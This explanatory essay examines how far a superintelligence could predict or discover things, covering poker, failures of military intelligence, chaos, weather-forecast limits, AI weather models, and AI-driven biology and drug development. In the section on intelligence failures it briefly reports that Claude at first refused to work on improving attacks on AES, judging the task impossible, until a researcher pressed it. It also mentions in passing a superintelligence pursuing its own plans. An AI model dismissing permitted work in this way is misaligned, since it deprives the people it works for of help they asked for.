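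Real poker has far too many situations to work out by hand, and even the best players make mistakes. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won more than $1.7 million in chips, or nearly $15 a hand, although it never saw its opponents' hidden cards and lost many hands. It relied on calculating a strategy that was close to unbeatable, not on working out what its opponents were thinking. Each night it repaired weaknesses that the professionals had begun to exploit.

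The poker program Libratus is good evidence that hidden information can leave a lot of room for superhuman performance. But poker has fixed rules and a known deck, and a program can practise by playing against itself, as with Go. In war, a general may not know what weapons the enemy has or even who the enemy is.

### Missing or misread?

Governments have often failed to see an attack coming, and sceptics cite these failures as evidence of AI's limits. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, argues in Lawfare that even the most capable AI will not end such surprises. In each of his examples, it matters whether the information was missing or people had it and misread it, because better reasoning helps only with the second problem.

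In 1962, the United States lacked crucial photographs of Cuba because its U-2 spy planes did not fly over the island for 38 days while officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Brenner thinks an AI trained only on historical data would tend to repeat the analysts' mistake of relying on precedent. Yet John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that there were Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before anyone had photographed them. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would hardly have sent so many anti-aircraft missiles there unless they were protecting something valuable. A better reasoner with the same files might have agreed with him and pressed for flights sooner, but it would still have needed the photographs to be sure.

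Israel failed to anticipate Egypt's attack in 1973 mainly because it misread the evidence. Its head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite what Brenner calls "ample evidence" that it meant to. Egypt had made some of that evidence ambiguous by holding repeated exercises near the canal, so troops gathering there no longer clearly signalled war. But an exercise did not explain why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt shortly before the attack.

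Suppose an analyst had put the chance of war at 5 percent, and judged such an evacuation ten times as likely before a war as at other times. The evacuation would have raised the odds of war from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34 percent, which is surely enough to justify precautions. But an analyst who starts at zero will stay at zero whatever the evidence.

Brenner argues that AI cannot cure closed minds. This is a fair warning about AI advisers, since leaders can always ignore them. It applies less to a superintelligence pursuing its own plans, which would not have to convince a sceptical general. But AI systems can have closed minds too, as Brenner also suggests. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, the model at first refused to engage because it thought the task was impossible. It found the better attack only after a researcher kept pressing it.

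Before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, senior American officers refused to run a war game of such an attack because they thought it too improbable. An AI could run thousands of war games, including improbable ones. But it would still face what Brenner calls Handel's paradox. The riskier an operation looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. A defender who understands the paradox will guard against unlikely attacks as well as likely ones, but can't guard every target. If the attacker picks one of ten equally valuable targets at random and the defender can protect only three, the attack will hit an unprotected target 70 percent of the time, however intelligent the defender is.

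## Chaotic systems and the limits of weather forecasting

Chaotic systems can be as hard to predict as an attacker who deliberately picks a target at random. Small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow so quickly that forecasts can fail even when nobody is hiding information and scientists know the system's rules exactly.

### How quickly errors grow

Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The initial error is the error in the initial conditions, the state of the system at the moment the forecast starts. After a time t, it has grown to roughly

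error = initial error · e^(λt),

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives

t = (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error).

If the tolerated error equals the error of a guess based on long-run averages, t is the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than that guess.

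Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every three days. If the thermometers are wrong by half a degree and the forecaster can tolerate an error of four degrees, the forecast lasts for three doublings, or nine days. Halving the thermometers' error adds only one more doubling, or three days. An 18-day forecast would require an initial error of a sixteenth of a degree, and a 36-day forecast would require about a thousandth of a degree.

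How much this matters depends on λ. Laplace took astronomy as his model for prediction, and chaos there is very slow. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in them take about ten million years to grow tenfold, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the growth of errors for an idealised pinball table. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. Imagine two shots that travel in the same direction but a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at angles that differ by at least d/R. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the two paths now diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the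 next disk, their separation is at least

(2L ÷ R) × d = 5 × d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of at least 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one shot could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it.

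Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and measuring the ball ten times as precisely buys ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.4 more bounces. With a camera that locates the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, nobody could predict more than about five bounces. A superintelligence using the same camera could do no better, because the geometry is already simple enough for a person to do with a ruler and compass. (Skilled players keep the ball away from these disks when they can.)

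Heninger concludes that no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can determine the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom. He bases this limit partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a rule of quantum physics that restricts how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be known. This overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would permit a precision of about 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom. The width of an atom is still a sensible practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. But the exact limit hardly matters, because ten million times the precision would extend the forecast only from about 12 bounces to about 22.

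### What chaos leaves predictable

Heninger and Johnson use the same reasoning to argue that chaos would constrain even an unlimited intelligence. Every instrument has finite precision, every computer calculation has some numerical error, and no system is completely isolated from its surroundings. Heat and quantum effects add more uncertainty at the smallest scales. A superintelligence could reduce some of these errors but not remove all of them, and chaos would amplify the errors that remained.

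This argument is convincing for any system that scientists have shown to be chaotic and whose error growth rate they have measured. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that most systems people care about are messier than a pinball table, which makes it harder to prove anything about them. For example, they suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, but call the question partly unsolved.

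They also accept that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Rome on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be drier than November. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* how little such a forecast depends on the initial conditions. They ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, feeding each forecast back in as the start of the next. Several broke down, one after about eight days. The most robust model, Aurora, produced fictional daily weather but realistic seasons. Its output became realistic even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave it January weather labelled as June, its output shifted to June conditions within days.

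In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first forecasts how the climate will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. This may be possible when something slow to change, such as sea surface temperature, influences the weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reports skilful forecasts, months ahead, of the sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Lorenz noted that some forecasts over time are easy, such as that the next ice age will not begin within the next century. The second kind of prediction works out how the climate would differ under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide, and does not require forecasting the weather on any particular day.

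Even long-run statistics can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems settle into different patterns depending on how they start, and that in others the statistics themselves drift chaotically. Lorenz discussed the possibility that the Earth's climate has two such patterns, one with ice ages and one without, and can stay in either for a very long time before switching.

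Forecasters can also predict how reliable a forecast will be. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions. The sooner the forecasts spread apart, the less predictable the weather is. Relief agencies now use the share of forecasts that show a disaster to decide whether to send supplies before it happens.

### The two-week limit

The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. This estimate comes from experiments in which researchers ran a weather model twice from slightly different initial conditions and measured how quickly the two runs diverged. In 1965 Lorenz did this with a model that described the atmosphere with 28 numbers, and found that small errors doubled in about four days. In 1966 a panel led by Jule Charney used more realistic models and estimated a doubling time of five days.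 *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the limit to this panel, which put it at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

As models improved, the estimated doubling time shrank, and by 1969 it was three days. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) measured it from existing forecasts. ECMWF made a ten-day forecast every day, so each date had a forecast made one day earlier, another made two days earlier, and so on. The one-day and two-day forecasts for a Tuesday differ slightly because the one-day forecast uses newer observations. Lorenz compared the two-day and three-day forecasts for Wednesday, from the same two runs, to see how much that difference had grown in a day. Over 100 days of forecasts, the doubling time for small errors was 2.4 days.

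Large errors grew more slowly, since a forecast can hardly be more wrong than a weather map picked at random. Lorenz described this with the formula

growth rate = a·E − b·E²,

where E is the error and a and b are constants. While E is small, the first term dominates and the growth is exponential. As E increases, the second term slows the growth and finally stops it.

Lorenz also compared the forecasts with the actual weather. The forecasts diverged from the weather roughly twice as fast as they diverged from each other, so much of the error came from faults in the model, not from chaos. He concluded that forecasters could eventually predict the weather ten days ahead as well as they then predicted it seven days ahead. But he warned that errors might grow faster in a more realistic model, which would leave less room for improvement.

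The two-week figure is therefore an estimate from models, not a law of physics. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares it to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" in 1969. More recent simulations detailed enough to include thunderstorms put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Today's best models usefully forecast large-scale weather about nine or ten days ahead. If the limit is between two and three weeks, a perfect forecaster could at most roughly double that lead time.

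### The real butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, a forecaster can extend the forecast as far as they like by making the initial error small enough. Lorenz suspected that the atmosphere does not allow this. Errors in the position of a storm system 1,000 km across double in about three days, but errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds faster still. Even a forecaster who observed every large storm perfectly would know little about the eddies. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz estimated that within about a day, errors at these small scales cause errors in the large-scale weather of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed. These errors then double every three days, just as errors in the initial large-scale observations would.

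Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the "real" butterfly effect and illustrates it with some simple arithmetic. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and ignore any variation within a box. Suppose that a model predicts storms accurately for seven days, and that its owners buy a computer that can handle boxes half as wide. The model now includes smaller details, but errors in those details grow twice as fast, so the improvement buys only three and a half more days. The next halving buys half as much again, and the total is

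7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Halving the width of the boxes ten times would bring the forecast to 13.99 days, and further halvings would never take it past 14. In ordinary chaos, with errors that double every three days, halving the initial error ten times would add 30 days to the forecast, and the next ten halvings would add another 30. Making boxes half as wide in all three dimensions also takes eight times as many of them, so the first three halvings in Palmer's example would take 512 times as many boxes and extend the forecast to 13 days.

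The term "butterfly effect" comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today responding to Palmer, argues that a real butterfly could not, because friction between air molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. But forecasters cannot observe every cloud and gust either, and these are much larger than a butterfly.

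Palmer's total of 14 days depends on the numbers he chose, and the atmosphere may not have a fixed limit of this kind. He notes that nobody has proved whether the equations of fluid motion imply one, a question related to a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Lorenz's original calculation used simplified equations for a two-dimensional flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* points out that scientists accept Lorenz's theory more widely than the model behind it.

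Simulations suggest that better data would extend forecasts by less than ordinary chaos would allow. If errors double every 2.4 days, cutting the initial error to a tenth should add about eight days to a forecast. In a 2019 study, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that such an improvement over today's data would add only five or six days, extending useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

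### Forecasts that started from hindsight

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They have outperformed the best physics-based models on standard measures for forecasts of up to ten days, and can run at least 10,000 times faster. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that chaos sets the same limit on both kinds of model, whatever their design or training.

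*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to look for initial conditions that would have produced better forecasts. They started with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran a forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. GraphCast's design let them calculate how a small change to each number in the initial conditions would affect the forecast error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, then ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of weather, then for the first five, and so on.

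Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. At ten days, the squared error fell by an average of 86 percent and by at least 77 percent in every case. The average reduction means the typical error fell by about 63 percent. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in weather data. For 61 of the starting times, they calculated with more decimal places and matched the forecasts to 32 days of later weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal. The 27.5 days is for pressure patterns about five kilometres up, which GraphCast predicts best.

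No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the initial conditions. The pinball table shows why later observations are so informative. Suppose someone films a ball through 12 bounces. Each bounce magnifies the initial uncertainty fivefold, so even a blurry picture of where the ball ended up is enough to work out where it started to within about the width of an atom. But the film of that shot doesn't help predict the next one.

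Vonich and Hakim say they have shown only that such initial conditions exist, and that finding them in real time is an open problem. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to the initial conditions at every starting time reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from adjustments specific to the day, which they could calculate only because they knew what happened next.

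The adjustments may also partly compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted initial conditions to Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. This comparison is a little unfair to the method, since GraphCast starts from two weather maps six hours apart and Pangu-Weather can use only one. Even so, Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected errors in both the data and GraphCast.

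The result is still hard to dismiss, because Vonich and Hakim could not simply have stored the later weather in the initial conditions. In the longest runs, they could change only two weather maps but had to match the 128 that followed. They think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors affect it less than Lorenz believed.

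### Why AI models miss the butterfly effect

Another possible explanation is that GraphCast has learned an atmosphere that is more predictable than the real one. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the usual errors in the initial conditions to a thousandth of their size. These tiny errors grew explosively in a physics-based model, as expected from the real butterfly effect, but not in Pangu-Weather, another AI model.

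*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. But the study tested only one starting date, and in three of the models the small-scale errors were already near their maximum size, so they had no room to grow. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines AI with physical equations. Its small-scale errors started out more than ten times too weak and never caught up.

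In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both the accuracy of AI weather models and their lack of a butterfly effect to coarse training data. The weather records leave out most small clouds and gusts, and the models learn from snapshots that are usually 6 to 24 hours apart. A model can learn from these records how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather on average, but the records don't include the fast processes that make errors grow.

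Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design on versions of the data that differed in the time between snapshots and in whether they included the fast variables. The network trained on the most complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the coarsest data.

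The researchers found a similar tradeoff in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks for predicting the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when made by repeating the 24-hour step, but for only 2.0 days with the one-hour step. However, with the one-hour step, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in a physics-based model. Part of the drop in useful forecast length may come from the number of steps, because each step adds some error and a nine-day forecast takes 9 steps of 24 hours or 216 steps of one hour. The artificial atmosphere provides cleaner evidence because the researchers could add the fast variables without changing the number of steps.

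AI models can also run the weather backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. It remained accurate for 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart remained accurate for 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model fails almost immediately when run in reverse because it has to undo processes such as friction and mixing. The AI model's success suggests that it learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

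This weakens the case for a longer limit. GraphCast seems to lack the mechanism that is supposed to set the limit, so its month of accuracy does not show that the mechanism is weak in nature. Vonich and Hakim can reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. The two papers are compatible, since a smooth model might follow the real weather for a month if researchers use the later weather to correct its starting conditions. Forecasts that were accurate three or four weeks ahead without using the later weather would be much stronger evidence for a longer limit.

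### Forty years of records instead of 10^30

AI weather models have refuted a famous estimate of how much data forecasting needs. The simplest way to forecast from records is to find a past day with almost the same weather as today and predict that the weather will develop as it did then. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that finding two closely matching days across an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10^30 years of records, far longer than the universe's age of about 10^10 years.

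The number is so large because each additional feature that has to match makes a match rarer. Suppose the weather has 33 independent features, and each resembles today's on one day in ten. All 33 would match on one day in 10^33, or about once in 3 × 10^30 years.

AI models manage with about 40 years of records because they do not look for a matching day. They learn a general rule for how the weather changes over the next few hours, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that coarse data help by hiding the fastest error growth. The requirement of 10^30 years therefore applied to forecasting by finding a matching day, and did not show that no intelligence could learn to forecast the weather from records. It was more than 10^28 times the length of the records that AI models use.

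The AI models relied partly on physics, because scientists produce the records they learn from by using a physics-based model to combine measurements and fill the gaps between them. The new method removed the need for an absurd amount of data, but it has not extended ordinary forecasts past the two-week limit.

A shortage of records is a more serious problem for forecasts several weeks ahead, because these depend on slow changes in the ocean and atmosphere, and forty years of records include relatively few independent examples of such changes. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used one AI model to simulate about 15,000 years of weather and trained a second model on the simulation. After further training on real records, the second model forecast several weeks ahead about as well as ECMWF's system, and better than a model trained on real records alone.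 As with other synthetic data, the gain came from making better use of existing observations.

### What forecasters still have to measure

A better algorithm does not provide new observations of the weather. Palmer explains that when observations are a few tens of kilometres apart, they capture large weather patterns well, but errors at scales of about a kilometre are almost as large as they can be. A superintelligence could probably get more out of the existing observations. For example, the average adjustment Vonich and Hakim found strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements also suggest that the standard records understate it. But the correction brought only a small gain. Learning about individual clouds and gusts over a remote ocean would require more instruments there or better satellites.

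Unprecedented extremes are another problem, because the records contain no examples of them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI models performed poorly on such events, including one in which physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. AI models can sometimes forecast an event with no local precedent if something similar has happened elsewhere. Dubai's heavy rain in 2024 was unprecedented there, but comparable storms had occurred in other places.

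Knowledge of physics can partly replace the missing examples, since the laws of motion still apply in a storm stronger than any on record. A superintelligence could simulate many such storms without waiting for one. However, physics-based models also rely on approximate formulas for processes too small to simulate, such as cloud formation. Lorenz warned in 1975 that such a formula can fit the existing data well and still fail outside their range. Meteorologists need measurements from an unprecedented storm to find out whether the formula works in one, and they cannot produce such a storm on demand.

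## Why science still waits for experiments

Mathematicians don't have to wait for new data, as meteorologists do with an unprecedented storm. In 2026 AI models proved several famous conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and nobody had to collect new data. The axioms already determined the answers, just as 8,633 determines its factors, and only the reasoning was missing. But no axiom determines what a particular protein in a virus does. That depends on accidents of evolution, so biologists have to find out by observation.

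### An enzyme with an unknown function

A discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 shows how far an AI can get by reading existing biological data. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's scientists asked its model Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, each a copy of the model working on its own task, searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for about 21 hours without human help. They scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside these enzymes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists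 have turned into a gene-editing tool.

Conventional software would probably have missed the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses anomalies. Human experts notice anomalies, but they can't keep up with databases that double in size every four years. The data already existed, but there weren't enough experts to examine it closely.

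Finding out what the system does takes longer. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus presumably uses them for something. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last revised on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown. By then, five weeks had passed since the announcement, nearly forty times as long as the search took.

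To learn the function, biologists could purify the enzyme, give it the RNAs and see what DNA it makes. They could also disable each gene in turn and check whether the virus still infects bacteria. The results can be surprising. *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA* (Wang, Yoneyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a bacterial defence system with two reverse transcriptases. One copies an RNA template, as expected, but the other uses part of its own protein as the template, which overturned the idea that only DNA or RNA can be a template. According to IFLScience's *Scientists thought they knew how new DNA was made*, the researchers used an electron microscope to see how the frozen complex is put together. A superintelligence might have listed this possibility after reading the gene, but it would have needed evidence to prefer it to the ordinary mechanism.

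Some biologists think Anthropic made too much of its result. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Who found this cluster first is also disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and shared unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations. No public evidence settles the dispute, and neither group has published an explanation of what the cluster does.

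The history of CRISPR suggests how scientific work might divide between reasoning and experiment. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared sequences already in databases, reported that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and proposed that CRISPR was an immune system. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this by showing that bacteria became resistant to a virus after gaining a piece of its DNA. A better reasoner might have had Mojica's idea sooner, once the databases held enough viruses to produce a match, but someone would still have had to infect bacteria to confirm it.

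### What better reasoning saves

Good planning can reduce the number of experiments and their total time. If one of 1,024 blood samples is infected, repeatedly pooling and testing half of the remaining samples finds it in ten tests, but each test has to wait for the result of the last. If a test takes a month, the search takes ten months.

A cleverer design runs all ten tests at once. Each sample gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written in binary as a string of ten 0s and 1s. The first test uses a mixture of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second uses a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Sample 613 is 1001100101 in binary, so if it is the infected one, tests 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 come back positive and the rest negative. The results give the infected sample's number after one month.

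This design assumes that exactly one sample is infected and that there are no testing errors. If samples 1 and 2 were both infected, the results would point to sample 3, which is healthy. Testing extra mixtures can guard against such mistakes and still take far fewer tests than checking every sample. However, no arrangement of the samples shortens the month.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share w of a project's time is unavoidable waiting and that thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

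1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s).

In a ten-year project that is 60 percent waiting, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years. Infinitely fast thinking would cut it to six years, a speed-up of only 1.67 times, so any increase beyond the first tenfold saves less than five months.

The formula describes a single project, but most scientific projects fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, a laboratory that tries one after another will need ten attempts on average, or 100 years. A superintelligence that thought infinitely fast and picked projects with a 50 percent chance of success would need two attempts of six years each on average, or 12 years. That is about eight times as fast, and most of the gain comes from choosing better projects.

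### Where the years go in drug development

Developing a drug involves every kind of delay. The clinical figures in this table come from an analysis by BIO, a US biotechnology trade group, of trials between 2011 and 2020. The time for the first stage is a rough industry estimate.

| Stage | Typical time | Success rate | Main causes of delay or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, designing a molecule, testing it in animals | 5 to 6 years | varies widely | poor choice of candidates; biology |
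| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% | biology; recruitment |
| Phase 2: first serious test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | poor choice of candidates; recruitment; biology |
| Phase 3: large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | recruitment; biology |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% | regulation |

Multiplied together, the four clinical success rates imply that about 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, after an average of ten and a half years.

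AI has already sped up the design of molecules. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude on designing binders, which are small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch used to take months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude worked on its own for 48 hours, using up to 12,500 hours of time on high-end chips. It designed binders for 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of the designs worked. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude coordinated existing open-source design tools to do this. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that checking designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. A binder is also far from being a drug, which has to reach the right tissue and do no serious harm there. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies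 that tested the designs, rates Claude as at least an expert at using protein-design software, but says AI cannot yet cure every disease.

Animal tests and Phase 1 trials take time mainly because bodies take time to respond to a drug. Finding out what six months of daily doses do to an animal takes six months. In people, doctors start with a low dose, wait to see whether it causes harm, and raise it if it doesn't. A superintelligence could choose the doses better, but it would still have to wait for any side effects to appear.

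Most drug candidates that reach Phase 2 fail there, often because the drug doesn't work. By one count, lack of benefit explained 52 percent of failures in Phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015. In many of these cases, developers had picked the wrong target years earlier. Better use of existing data can help them choose targets. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Much of that genetic evidence came from studies of the general population, not from drug trials.

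In a Phase 3 trial, enrolling more patients can partly substitute for running the trial longer. Suppose a trial of a heart drug must observe 600 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2 percent of the patients have one each year. The trial then needs 30,000 patient-years, which means 10,000 patients for three years or 30,000 for one. Faster recruitment therefore saves time, but a one-year trial would miss a benefit that takes two years to appear.

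The Covid-19 vaccines show how much of the delay people can remove when they are determined to. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and producing the vaccine still took most of a year. US regulators authorised it that December, partly because tens of thousands of people volunteered for trials, the virus was spreading so fast that infections accumulated quickly, and the vaccine worked so well that the result was obvious. Regulators can also move faster in normal times, and in 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began offering some companies a review meant to take one or two months.

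### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Early results suggest that AI helps more with making good molecules than with predicting which ones will cure people. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase 1. Of these, 21 succeeded, a much higher rate than the industry's usual 52 percent. In Phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded, but ten drugs are too few to distinguish that rate from the usual 29 percent. If both rates held up and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 percent of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the market, a little more than twice the current share.

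Results since then are mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. The company had used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients divided among four groups. In the same year Recursion dropped a drug it had used AI to select for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up failed to confirm the promising early scans. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on computer simulation, beat a placebo in two large Phase 3 trials, though it acts on a target that researchers already had good reason to trust.

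The longer record of drug development gives reason not to expect too much from better tools. OpenAI cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), which Jack Scannell and colleagues named in 2012 after finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, many of the tools had become far cheaper and faster.

Scannell and Jim Bosley later offered an explanation. Drug companies choose among candidate drugs by testing them on a stand-in for a patient, such as a mouse or a dish of cells. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between the stand-in's results and the results in people by 0.1 can help more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. With a poor stand-in, faster screening mostly finds more molecules that work in the stand-in but not in people. A superintelligence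 might be good at inventing better stand-ins, but it would need results from patients to know that they were better.

### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

If a computer could predict an experiment's result, no one would have to run the experiment. The best example is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and measuring just one can take a researcher months or years. Many experts had thought the problem of predicting these shapes would remain unsolved for decades.

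AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured since the 1950s and collected in the public Protein Data Bank. The US organisation that runs the database estimates that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000, so replacing the whole training set would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from many species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to evolve together. Like the AI weather models, it found a general rule in existing measurements and applied it to new cases, which saved a great many experiments but depended on the earlier ones that had produced its data.

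Predicting how a whole cell responds to a change is much harder. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, and each pair can behave differently in each type of cell, so nobody can test them all. Most large collections of cell measurements record cells as researchers found them, so confounding remains a problem.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven AI models that predict how active each gene in a cell will be after an experimenter changes other genes. For changes to two genes at once, they compared the models with a rule that combines the separate effects, so that if one change doubles a gene's activity and another triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. None of the models predicted more accurately than this rule. They were also poor at predicting when two changes would reinforce each other,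 which is the main thing a biologist would want to learn from such a model.

Researchers at the biotechnology company Shift Bioscience replied that common ways of scoring these predictions give high scores to cautious guesses, and that several models do beat simple rules on better-calibrated scores. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good prediction. The test also covered a few current models and one kind of data, so the failure may be a limit of those methods. Data from more experiments that deliberately change genes would probably help, as the Protein Data Bank helped AlphaFold.

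Another approach is to skip the biological data and calculate everything from the laws of physics. titotal, who works on such calculations, explains why this is rarely possible. The equation that governs electrons is well known, but each electron affects all the others. Describing 28 electrons exactly, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, takes about 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

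Physicists therefore use approximations, which are faster but less accurate. One of titotal's examples is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED. The table shows titotal's estimates of how long two methods would take on a supercomputer.

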